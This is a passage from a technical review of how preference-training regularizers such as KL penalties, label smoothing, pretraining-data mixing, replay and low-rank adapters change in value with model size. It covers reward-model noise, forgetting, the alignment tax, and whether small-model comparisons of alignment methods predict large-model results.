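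Shen and colleagues also found that flipped labels made reward models less confident. On UltraFeedback, 30% noise lowered the calibration error of the 7-billion-parameter chat model from 0.183 to 0.086. This is expected, because the smoothed loss equals the average loss under random flips at rate ε. Noise therefore has some of the same effect as smoothing, provided that the model fits the average. More noise makes smoothing more valuable only when the model memorizes the flipped labels.

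Repeated passes over the same comparisons make memorization easier. In Wang, Zheng and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on training and held-out pairs rose together during the first pass, but only training accuracy kept rising in later passes. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model for five passes, and making half the labels random lowered its RewardBench accuracy from 84.3% to 75.7%. The paper has no single-pass run or second model size for comparison, so its results don't show how much of the drop came from memorization and how much from the loss of information in the labels.

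More comparisons should reduce the need for smoothing, because noise averages out and a developer with plenty of data has less reason to train on it repeatedly. Aouad and colleagues found that their scaling law fitted noisy labels less closely than clean ones, and they suspect that the noise needs more comparisons to average out. If developers enlarge their datasets along with their reward models, smoothing could lose value with scale, even though a larger model would need it more given the same data.

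### Separating noise, data and memorization

An experiment could distinguish these effects by labeling the comparisons with a gold reward model, so that the researchers know which labels are wrong. They would train reward models from one family at four or five sizes, with several values of ε including zero, and separately vary the flip rate, the number of comparisons and the number of passes.

The most informative control would be to redraw the flips on every pass, because a model can't memorize a wrong label that keeps changing. If smoothing gains value with size only when the flips are fixed, memorization is the cause. If it gains just as much with clean labels, the cause is overconfidence on correct pairs, such as those with the widest gaps in the 7-billion-parameter experiments. The researchers could also measure memorization by counting how often each reward model's ranking matches the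 wrong label on the flipped pairs.

Held-out accuracy would not be enough to measure V, since smoothing can change the size of reward gaps without changing which response scores higher. Measuring V would require using each reward model to train a policy of the same size, with the reward scores rescaled to a common spread and β retuned, and then scoring that policy with the gold model. Rescaling the unsmoothed reward models in the same way would show whether smoothing had changed what the models learned about preferences or had only made their scores smaller.

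## Protecting existing abilities during fine-tuning

Besides guarding against reward errors, regularizers preserve abilities a model had before fine-tuning, which would be useful even with a perfect reward. In controlled experiments with models of up to about a billion parameters, larger models forget less. Results for larger sizes conflict, and in OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments the largest model benefited most from this protection. Longer pretraining makes a model of a given size easier to damage, which seems to work against the benefit of added parameters.

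### Two remedies for the alignment tax

The alignment tax is the loss of other abilities that preference training causes. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* measured it by comparing InstructGPT models with the original GPT-3 models on public language benchmarks. It then tested two remedies, a stronger KL penalty and mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning.

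OpenAI tested a stronger KL penalty only on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Without mixing in pretraining data, the team raised the penalty's coefficient, β, as high as 2.0, 100 times the usual 0.02. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP, two reading comprehension tests, never fully recovered, and the reward fell significantly. Results were similar whether the reference model was GPT-3 or the supervised fine-tuned model.

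The pretraining mix worked much better. For every response the policy generated, OpenAI added eight examples of pretraining text for next-token prediction. At 1.3 billion parameters, a weight of 20 or more on the pretraining term restored both scores, and a suitable weight reduced reward only slightly. A weight of 27.8 worked well at all three model sizes. The mix doubled the training time.

The KL penalty probably failed because it compares the two models only on responses to the training prompts, most of which came from OpenAI's customers. It doesn't directly limit how the policy handles other inputs, such as a long passage followed by questions. Pretraining text covers far more kinds of input.

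The KL penalty was still useful alongside the mix. In a separate sweep with the mix turned on, people rated policies trained at β = 0 and β = 2 poorly, and rated those trained at about 0.01 to 0.02 highest. OpenAI did not state the model size for this sweep, so it provides no evidence about the effect of scale.

The published benchmark scores show how the benefit of the mix varied with model size. The table gives the points lost relative to GPT-3 when OpenAI trained without the mix, and the points gained by adding it. All prompts included a few worked examples.

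| Test | Lost, 1.3B | Lost, 6B | Lost, 175B | Gained by the mix, 1.3B | Gained, 6B | Gained, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading) | 10.8 | 10.0 | 17.8 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 18.0 |
| DROP (reading) | 3.8 | 3.0 | 7.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| QuAC (questions in dialogue) | 4.2 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 7.6 | 1.8 | 11.0 |
| French to English | 9.7 | 5.5 | 13.4 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 2.0 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 6.1 |

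Both the tax and the gain from the mix were largest at 175 billion parameters on all five tests. If Q is the benchmark score, these gains approximate V, because the same weight worked well at every model size. Three short classification tests showed no consistent pattern.

The mix also did the most harm to the smallest model. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, adding the mix cut the share of truthful and informative answers from 52.4% to 28.5% at 1.3 billion parameters, but only from 75.2% to 68.9% at 175 billion. The mix hardly changed labelers' overall preferences, so a developer who measured only those preferences would see almost no value in it at any model size.

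### Anthropic's opposite result

Bai and colleagues found that the tax disappeared in large models, as measured by average accuracy on seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and text completion. Their small models had "severe 'alignment taxes'". After RLHF, their 13- and 52-billion-parameter models scored higher when prompts had no worked examples and about the same when prompts had some. They used no pretraining mix, and their KL penalty was nearly negligible. They warn that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

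Different tests only partly explain why Anthropic's results disagree with OpenAI's. Anthropic didn't test translation, and HellaSwag is the only test in both its suite and the table. But the results differ on HellaSwag too, where OpenAI's largest model lost 3.2 points without the mix, while Anthropic's two largest models improved.

The training methods also differed. OpenAI first fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations, whereas Anthropic relied almost entirely on reinforcement learning. OpenAI also chose its learning rates by human ratings of the responses rather than by how well the model kept its existing abilities. It tried only two rates at 175 billion parameters, and a rate that was too high could explain some of the largest model's alignment tax.

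A benchmark score also combines what a model forgets during fine-tuning with what it gains. RLHF makes a large model better at working out what kind of answer is needed, which can hide a loss of knowledge or skill. Worked examples in the prompt leave less room for this gain because they already show the model what to do. That may be why Anthropic's large models improved only when tested without such examples.

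### A formula for forgetting

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured forgetting more directly. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, and then trained them on up to 30 million tokens from one of twelve domains, such as scientific papers or emails. Between 0% and 5% of the training text came from the original pretraining data, a technique known as replay. They stopped each run when the loss on held-out text from the new domain was lowest, then measured how much the loss on pretraining text had risen. One formula fitted all the sizes:

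rise in loss = A · F^v / ( (1 + B · p) · N )^u + E

F is the number of fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of parameters and p is the replayed share. The constants A, B, E, u and v depend on the domain. The model forgets more with more fine-tuning tokens because it trains for longer before its loss on the new domain stops improving. E is a floor of about 0.05 nats, which Bethune and colleagues attribute mainly to resuming training at a higher learning rate than the one used at the end of pretraining.

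In the formula, replay acts like an increase in model size. For scientific papers B is 544, so replaying 1% has the same effect on forgetting as making the model 6.4 times larger. For mathematics problems, which look much less like the pretraining data, it has the same effect as making the model 92 times larger. Replay had little effect on the loss in the new domain, and sometimes lowered it when data was scarce.

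The table applies the fitted constants for scientific papers to 30 million fine-tuning tokens and leaves out the floor E.

| Model size | Rise without replay (nats) | Rise with 1% replay | Saved by replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| 334 million | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 1.27 billion | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The value of replay therefore shrinks nearly 13-fold over this range. If the fine-tuning data grows in proportion to the model, the value shrinks only 4.5-fold. It still shrinks because u is larger than v, which was true in all twelve domains.

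The trend reverses when forgetting is measured in compute. Lowering a large model's loss by even a few hundredths of a nat takes a great deal of pretraining. Bethune and colleagues calculate that forgetting wastes far more GPU time in large models than in small ones, although small models can lose up to 80% of their pretraining progress.

Bethune and colleagues also fitted the formula to models of up to 334 million parameters and used it to predict somewhat larger runs. Its average error for the two largest sizes was 0.83% of the total loss, which is large compared with the forgetting itself. If the loss is 3 nats, for instance, the error is 0.025 nats, about half of what the largest model forgets in the table. The experiments cover only next-token training on new text, and a policy trained with RLHF may forget at a different rate.

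### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adapters, or LoRA, can also protect old abilities. An adapted layer replaces its frozen weight matrix W with

W + s · (B · A)

where s is a fixed scale and A and B are narrow matrices that training adjusts. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, which makes 65,536 numbers in total, or 0.4% as many. The adapter can change the layer's output in at most 8 directions. It does not limit how large those changes are, so it cannot guarantee a small KL divergence.

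*Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (Sun, Gupta and Iyyer, 2023) tested whether LoRA makes the KL penalty unnecessary. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model was trained with PPO, adjusting 0.2% as many parameters as the full model has. Language models then compared its responses with those of an older OpenAI model. Its win rate was 48.2% without a KL penalty, 46.7% with the standard penalty at β = 0.02, and 47.5% with a version that ignored negative KL estimates.

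Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA already regularizes the policy. They lacked the resources to test this by removing the KL penalty while training all the weights. They also used only one dataset and tried no larger models. They kept the KL coefficient β at 0.02, so a weaker penalty might have helped. A penalty based on Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of KL raised the win rate to 49.8%, so regularization still had some value under LoRA. They also found that PPO made responses less factual and that LoRA largely prevented this.

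LoRA restricts larger models more at the same rank. In a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, a rank-8 adapter has 0.2% as many parameters as the matrix, half the share in the earlier example. Comparing model sizes at a fixed rank therefore also changes how strongly LoRA regularizes.

LoRA also limits what the model can learn. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck et al., 2026) fine-tuned models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on legal tasks with adapters of different ranks. Lower ranks reduced forgetting but also reduced the gain in legal performance. Merging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones had the same effect, as would a penalty that only stops training sooner.

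### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Reinforcement learning can preserve old abilities without an explicit regularizer. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They tried many hyperparameter settings for each method. When models from both methods were equally good at the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning did much better on six unrelated benchmarks.

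They explain the difference by how far each method moves the policy. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, with many different wordings. A policy that drops the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions is always right, and its KL divergence from the original model is log 5, or 1.6 nats. Reinforcement learning tends towards such a policy because it reinforces correct answers that the model has written. Supervised fine-tuning may instead teach the model to copy one correct answer. If the original model gives that answer once in a million tries, the KL divergence is 13.8 nats.

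Across methods and settings, the KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting for the language models and 96% for a small network that classified digit images as odd or even. In the small network, the researchers could work out which correct labels required the least change. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

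A KL penalty does not necessarily prevent forgetting. OpenAI tried one with β = 2.0, and it failed. One possible reason is the direction of the divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL(ref, π), which mainly reflects behavior the policy has lost, while OpenAI penalized KL(π, ref). GRPO's usual penalty approximates KL(ref, π), so it may protect old abilities better, but no one has directly compared how the two directions affect forgetting.

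In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue that poor hyperparameter tuning accounts for much of the forgetting in supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to use tools under two settings. The model trained with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1 point lower on the new task but 9.3 points higher on old abilities. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU, well-tuned supervised training matched GRPO on that task with essentially no forgetting.

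Joshi and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, in which the model trains on its own responses, guided by a copy of itself that can see the correct answer. Their hardest task was questions from the US bar exam. When they allowed old abilities to fall by at most 3 points, supervised fine-tuning gained 7.3 points on the exam and self-distillation gained 18.5. On the science and tool-use tasks, the two methods were about equal.

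DPO complicates the explanation because it trains on fixed responses yet causes little forgetting. When Thede and colleagues matched training conditions, general abilities fell by an average of 12.7% after supervised fine-tuning and by less than 3% after DPO. The reference model in DPO's loss may provide some of the protection that reinforcement learning gets from training on the model's own responses.

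### Fragility after long pretraining

Developers now pretrain models on far more text than before. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that this extra pretraining can make the fine-tuned model worse. They fine-tuned checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. The base model kept improving throughout pretraining, but after fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval and about 2% lower on a science benchmark than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion.

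To find the cause, they pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then either added random noise of a fixed size to the weights or fine-tuned at a fixed learning rate. In both cases, the damage to the original abilities grew steadily with the length of pretraining and eventually outweighed the improvement from the extra tokens.

A simplified linear model suggests why. In this model, pretraining learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength x lowers the loss by x², but noise in the weights now damages that feature too, which adds at least k · x, where k depends on the amount of noise. The net change is at least

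x · (k − x)

so learning a feature weaker than k makes the model worse once the noise arrives. Longer pretraining adds more of these weak features.

In the same theory, a regularizer that penalizes distance from the pretrained weights delays the point at which more pretraining becomes harmful, but the model learns the new task less well. Lower learning rates had a similar effect in the experiments. Protection should therefore prevent more damage as pretraining gets longer, though its net value also depends on how much it limits learning of the new task. Springer and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, which may be less affected because it tends to change the policy less.

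A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such decline when trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Its size may have protected it, but it had also seen far fewer tokens per parameter, about 430 by the end of training, whereas the smaller model began to decline at about 2,500. If the decline depends on this ratio, the larger model would need more than 17 trillion tokens to reach the same point.

### Parameter count and pretraining length

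Bethune and colleagues pretrained every model on 100 tokens per parameter, so their larger models also had longer pretraining. Forgetting still fell with model size. If longer pretraining makes models more fragile at these sizes too, their results understate how much the additional parameters reduced forgetting.

InstructGPT better separates the effect of model size from that of pretraining length, because OpenAI had pretrained GPT-3 models of every size on about 300 billion tokens. Longer pretraining therefore cannot explain why the 175-billion-parameter model's scores fell the most without the pretraining mix. Its higher starting scores left more room for a drop, but its SQuADv2 score also fell by the largest percentage, 26% compared with 18% and 16% for the smaller models.

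In more recent models, forgetting has little relation to size. Thede and colleagues fine-tuned seven models of 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal and medical data and measured a wide range of abilities. Smaller models lost more of their ability to cite sources correctly, but most abilities showed no consistent trend with size. Differences between the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families were much clearer. After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter model kept its scores on general knowledge and instruction following, but its multilingual performance fell by 16.4%. The team used a fixed training configuration, so tuning the learning rate separately for each model might have revealed a trend.

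Two other comparisons also found that model size had at most a small effect on forgetting. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters forgot little after brief training on reasoning examples, and the larger ones forgot slightly less. Joshi and colleagues repeated their analysis on a 14-billion-parameter model and again found severe forgetting at high learning rates and little or none at suitable ones.

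Adding parameters probably reduces the need for protection in models of up to about a billion parameters. For models of several billion or more, there is no good reason to expect a further reduction, and the learning rate, training method and model family matter more than size. Small models with very long pretraining may need the most protection, since they have little spare capacity and many weakly learned features. Repeating Bethune and colleagues' experiments with several pretraining lengths at each size would test this directly.

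## Whether small-scale comparisons predict large-scale results

A developer who tests alignment methods on small models may want to use the results to predict the ranking of the methods on large models, the best settings for one method, or the learning curve of a chosen recipe. In published experiments, learning curves have carried over best and rankings worst. Deciding whether a regularizer is worth using means ranking two recipes, because its value V is the difference between the recipe with it and the recipe without it.

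### Eight algorithms at four sizes

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) is one of the broadest comparisons across model sizes, with about 240 training runs. The core experiment used about 55 of those runs to compare eight algorithms on instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The models trained on the 7,473 grade-school math problems in GSM8K's training set. All the algorithms used the same code, optimizer and learning rate.

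Five of the eight methods learn from fixed data: supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions, DPO, IPO, SimPO (which has no reference model) and KTO (which uses single responses marked good or bad instead of pairs). The other three are versions of GRPO without a KL penalty. The table shows the share of test problems solved. SGRPO is the GRPO version that did best.

| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion (LoRA) |
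|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | not run | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| SGRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | not run | not run |

Among the five methods that learn from fixed data, SimPO came last at the three smaller sizes and first at 7 billion parameters, while supervised fine-tuning fell from first at 1.5 billion to last at 7 billion. Li concludes that rankings at 3 billion parameters or below do not predict rankings at 7 billion. If so, a developer who dropped SimPO after testing it on small models would have dropped the best of the five for the larger model. The result would also suggest that using a reference model helps small models and hinders larger ones.

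### What lies behind the reversal

The scores in the table above count an answer only if it appears in the required format. Li also scored some models with a rule that takes a number from the response whatever its format. The table below uses that rule, and its figures for models with 1.5 billion parameters come from an earlier set of runs.

| Method | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
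| Starting model | not reported | 62.9% | not reported |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.6% | 44.3% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 49.8% | 42.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 52.3% | not run | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | not reported | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 43.1% | 40.6% | 81.0% |

Under the flexible rule, DPO leads at 7 billion parameters and SimPO is fourth of five. The flexible rule has faults too. It scored SimPO's 7-billion-parameter policy lower than the strict rule did, presumably because it sometimes picked the wrong number out of a response. A ranking that depends on how a program extracts the answers is weak evidence about which method aligns a model better. Supervised fine-tuning falls from first to last under both rules, so that result is more credible. The 7-billion-parameter model already solved three quarters of the problems, so it had less to learn from the worked solutions.

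The 3-billion-parameter results are weak evidence about the methods. The starting model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the flexible one, so it usually got the answer right but wrote it in the wrong format. Training then lowered the flexible score by about 20 points with each of the three methods for which Li reports that score.

This also undermines Li's estimate of the effect of scale. With LoRA at both sizes, DPO's strict score rose by 67.9 points between 3 and 7 billion parameters, which Li attributes to model scale. But the starting model's score rose by 65.1 points, mostly because the larger model followed the format. The gain from DPO training rose only from 5.3 to 8.0 points.

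Li trained the 7-billion-parameter models with low-rank adapters (LoRA) and had no full fine-tuning runs at that size for comparison. At 3 billion parameters, LoRA and full fine-tuning gave similar strict scores, so Li ruled out LoRA as the cause of the reversal. This evidence is weak because the 3-billion-parameter model's strict scores mostly measured formatting.

The learning rate also complicates the comparison. Li used the same rate, 10⁻⁶, for LoRA and full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. The ratio depends on how the adapter is set up, and *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* identifies a common set-up in which the two best rates are the same. If the tenfold ratio applies to Li's runs, the 7-billion-parameter policies took much smaller effective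 steps than the smaller policies did. Small steps also regularize training, and a method without a reference model could benefit most from them.

SimPO's settings may also have been poor. Li set its β to 0.1 and its target margin to 0.5, while *Pre-DPO* searched values of β from 2 to 2.5. SimPO multiplies the difference in average log-probability per token by β before comparing it with the target. At β = 0.1, the preferred response reaches the target only when its average log-probability per token is 5 nats higher than the rejected response's, which makes each token about 150 times as likely on average. The loss therefore pushes almost as hard at the end of training as at the start. The 1.5-billion-parameter result may show only that this setting works badly for small models.

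Chance is another possible explanation. Li found that a bug had given every run the same data order regardless of its random seed, so many supposedly repeated runs were identical. After Li fixed the bug and retrained the 1.5-billion-parameter models with three seeds, SimPO's score fell from 43.4% to an average of 38.7%. Li did not rerun the 7-billion-parameter models, so each score there effectively comes from one run. Each of those scores also has a standard error of about 1 point from the choice of the 1,319 test problems alone. SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO could easily disappear in a second run.

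On MATH, the harder set of competition problems, the methods barely differed. Five policies with 1.5 billion parameters scored between 26.5% and 27.0%, a spread of 0.5 points, compared with 19.3 points on GSM8K. Li describes the order on MATH as another reversal, but with 5,000 problems each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the differences are too small to establish any order.

Li did not run SGRPO, the best method at 1.5 billion parameters, on the larger models. Li's experiments show that a ranking can change between sizes when researchers keep one set of hyperparameters, but they do not show that the ranking of well-tuned methods changes. They also include no sweep of β from which to calculate V.

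### Nineteen comparisons with DPO

Li also trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with 20 preference methods, using five seeds for each. One method was ordinary DPO, and Li compared the other 19 with it. Running 19 tests at the usual 5% threshold should produce about one false positive, so Li divided the threshold by 19 and required p < 0.0026.

No method beat DPO by that standard, and only SimPO differed significantly, scoring 11.5 points worse. ORPO, which adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning and uses no reference model, scored highest, at 53.9% against DPO's 49.8% (p = 0.013). IPO gained 2.6 points (p = 0.06), and conservative DPO, which adds label smoothing to DPO, gained 1.0 point (p = 0.49).

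Li concludes that changing the loss function improves scores by about 1 point and that developers can safely use ordinary DPO. The tests are too weak to support this. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds. With five runs per method and the corrected threshold, a variant would need a true advantage of 7 or 8 points to have an 80% chance of passing. A regularizer that really added 4 points would usually fail.

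The five runs of each method may also not be independent, since 12 of the 20 methods ended with exactly the same training loss for all five seeds. Because Li used default settings for each variant, the comparison measures the defaults as much as the methods. At most, it suggests being suspicious of claims that a new preference loss brings large gains. It doesn't show how any of these differences would change in a larger model.

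### The curve of one recipe

Researchers have had much more success predicting how a single recipe will improve with more training. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. They trained a dense 8-billion-parameter model and Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters and 16 experts. Every 100 steps, they measured the average share of correct answers (the pass rate) on 1,000 problems held out from training.

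They fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate R as a function of compute C, in GPU-hours:

R(C) = S + (A − S) / (1 + (H/C)^B)

S is the pass rate at the start, and A is the pass rate the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. H is the compute at which the policy has made half of its eventual gain, since the denominator equals 2 when C = H. B sets how steep the curve is. At C = 4H, a policy with B = 1 has made 80% of its eventual gain and one with B = 2 has made 94%. H and B therefore describe how efficiently the policy improves, and A describes how good it can become.

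Khatri and colleagues left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run, where the pass rate follows a different pattern, and fitted the curve to an early part of the remaining data. For their longest run, on the 8-billion-parameter model, the curve fitted to data up to 50,000 GPU-hours correctly predicted the pass rate up to 100,000. For Scout, the curve fitted to data up to 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000. Three runs of the same recipe gave ceilings that varied by at most 0.015, so the researchers treat differences of less than 0.02 as noise.

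The choice of formula affects the prediction. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the usual formula for pretraining, to the first half of the long run, and it predicted a ceiling of 100%. The S-shaped curve predicted 64.5%, close to where the run levelled off.

These predictions extend a run by a factor of two or three on the same model. Khatri and colleagues did not use the smaller model's curve to predict Scout's. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tried to predict across sizes. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics with GRPO, and repeated each configuration three times. The share of problems that a policy failed to solve, L, fell with compute or data X roughly as

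log L = −k · log X + E

where k measures how efficiently the policy learns and E sets the level of the line. For a model with N parameters, k = K/(1 + N₀/N), so it rises with size towards a maximum K and reaches half of K at N = N₀. A fit to the models of up to 32 billion parameters closely predicted k for the 72-billion-parameter model. But the formula gives no rule for E, so it predicts how fast a larger model will improve and not the score it will reach. The gains in k were already small beyond 32 billion parameters. The same formula also fitted Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters.

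Tan and colleagues used the same settings at every model size, including a KL coefficient of 0.001, so their curves are comparable across sizes but don show whether the penalty helped. The curves were predictable only for the skill being trained. On logic puzzles, which were not in the training data, the larger models got worse as mathematics training went on. A penalty that protects other abilities could have been useful there even if it did not improve the mathematics curve.

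### Early leaders that lost

A choice that speeds up learning may leave the ceiling unchanged or lower it. The table gives the fitted values for several changes that Khatri and colleagues tested on their final recipe, ScaleRL. Every row except the one on batch size starts from the 8-billion-parameter model with a batch of 768 responses and about 14,000 tokens per response.

| Change | Ceiling | GPU-hours to half the gain |
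|---|---|---|
| Response limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | 0.610 → 0.645 | 2,542 → 11,272 |
| Batch from 512 to 2,048 responses | 0.605 → 0.645 | 2,818 → 10,909 |
| 8 billion parameters to Scout | 0.610 → 0.710 | 2,542 → 4,242 |
| Responses per problem from 8 to 32, same batch | 0.585 → 0.595 | 2,542 → 2,936 |

The first two changes raise the ceiling but slow the policy about fourfold. The effect on a ranking can be large. For example, suppose the starting pass rate is 30%, an invented figure, and use the fitted values for the two response limits.

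| GPU-hours | 14,000-token limit | 32,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 52% | 34% |
| 16,000 | 60% | 53% |
| 50,000 | 61% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 61% | 64% |

The shorter limit is far ahead at 4,000 GPU-hours, and the curves don't cross until about 35,000. A developer who compared the two at 4,000 GPU-hours would choose the wrong one for a long run. Khatri and colleagues saw the same kind of reversal in their real runs with both response length and batch size.

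Their tests of limits on policy updates are the most relevant to regularizers. DAPO's loss clips each token's probability ratio, as PPO does, but with a higher upper limit. GSPO, which clips whole responses, and CISPO, which caps each token's weight, both reached substantially higher ceilings than DAPO's loss. Loosening DAPO's upper clipping limit first raised its ceiling and then lowered it. CISPO gave almost the same results with caps of 4, 5 and 8.

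Other choices mostly affected efficiency. These included how the loss averages over tokens, how the code normalizes advantages, and whether a penalty or a forced interruption controls response length. Streaming new weights to the programs that generate responses, instead of alternating between generation and training, also mainly made learning faster.

However, the effect of a choice depended on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues computed the model's output layer at higher numerical precision in their early baseline, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Removing the higher precision from the finished recipe barely affected the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling. Switching the finished recipe back to DAPO's loss slowed learning but also left the ceiling within the margin of error. Several components guard against the same instabilities, so removing one does little harm while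 the others remain. V for a KL penalty could likewise be large in a bare recipe and close to zero in one with other safeguards, at the same model size.

Two of the stability problems were worse on Scout. The higher precision improved Scout even within the finished recipe. GSPO sometimes diverged on both models, but restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed only the 8-billion-parameter runs. Testing only the smaller model would have made GSPO look almost as good as CISPO and the higher precision look nearly useless. But fewer than 2% of Scout's responses were cut off at the length limit, compared with up to 5% for most of training on the smaller model, so Scout needed less help controlling length. Scout is also a mixture-of-experts model, so these differences do not come from size alone.

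CISPO also performed very differently in two studies that used different settings. It was the best loss in Khatri and colleagues' experiments but failed in Li's, with an accuracy of 5.2% at 1.5 billion parameters. Li restricted the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2, which clipped 73% to 85% of the tokens. Khatri and colleagues used a much higher upper limit and no lower limit.

Neither the starting recipe nor ScaleRL includes a KL penalty, so the study cannot be used to measure the penalty's value. But a KL penalty is designed to slow changes to the policy. If it also raises the performance ceiling in some setting, a short comparison would be especially likely to miss that benefit.

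### Settings that change with scale

In pretraining, researchers can often calculate the right learning rate for a large model by tuning a small one. The standard method, the maximal update parameterization, rescales the learning rate and the initial weights of each layer so that training behaves similarly at every width. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that the best learning rate then carried over between widths but still fell as runs got longer. According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), the method works mainly in the early stages of training, and extending it requires adjustments to weight decay. So even in pretraining, the strength of a regularizer such as weight decay does not always carry over unchanged.

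Alignment training has no equally well-tested rule for β, and the best DPO settings for small Qwen3 models transferred badly to larger ones. Some other reinforcement learning settings change in a regular way. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to find out how to set the number of problems per batch, responses per problem and updates when their product, the total number of sampled responses, is fixed.

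The best number of responses per problem rose with the total budget and then levelled off. It levelled off at about 512 on easy problems, where even 2,048 brought no further improvement, and earlier on hard problems. A developer who reused the best number from a short run in a long one would therefore choose too few, but the trend shows which way to adjust. The point where it levelled off varied with the model and the dataset, so the exact number does not carry over to other setups. The best learning rate rose with the square root of the batch size, so a batch eight times as large needed a rate about 2.8 times as high.

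Cheng and colleagues also tested a KL penalty together with an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. Using both gave the highest reward on problems the model initially solved 30% to 60% of the time. On problems it initially solved at most 6% of the time, using both destabilized training, and removing them worked better. They suspect the entropy bonus causes the instability on hard problems and think a KL penalty can delay it.

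This result suggests that comparisons across sizes can mislead, because the same problem may be hard for a 1-billion-parameter model and easy for a 30-billion-parameter one. With a fixed set of problems, the pair of regularizers could appear to gain value with size only because the problems become easier. If researchers chose harder problems for larger models, as developers often do, the trend could disappear or reverse.

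Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, extrapolated further, but for agents in two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, rather than language models. They used the best batch sizes and learning rates at small budgets to predict the best settings at ten times the compute. The predicted settings scored 32.0 in Starpilot and 63.5 in Craftax, compared with 32.3 and 64.8 for the best settings in a full search. The best strength for an entropy bonus was the same at all the small budgets they tried. That is the closest result to a constant best β, though it does not show whether the bonus became more or less valuable.

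The accuracy of the predictions depended strongly on the measure of performance. The average game score extrapolated badly, especially in Craftax. Zheng and colleagues did better with Elo ratings, which they calculated by comparing every pair of agents on the same game levels and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the win rates. At 100 times the compute of the runs used to make the predictions, the predicted ratings were about 80 points too high in both games, an error of 11 percentage points in the expected win rate. That error is small for such a long extrapolation, but larger than many differences between alignment methods.

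A smooth overall trend also hid a local reversal in Craftax, where a larger model beat a smaller one at 10^14 operations, lost to it at 3 × 10^14 and beat it again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues think that agents at the middle budget were switching from fighting enemies to finding the entrance to a dungeon. An agent that replaces one skill with another needs no extra capacity, so the smaller model benefited from seeing more of the game for the same compute. A comparison at any one of the three budgets would have been misleading about at least one of the others.

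### Why curves can be predictable when rankings are not

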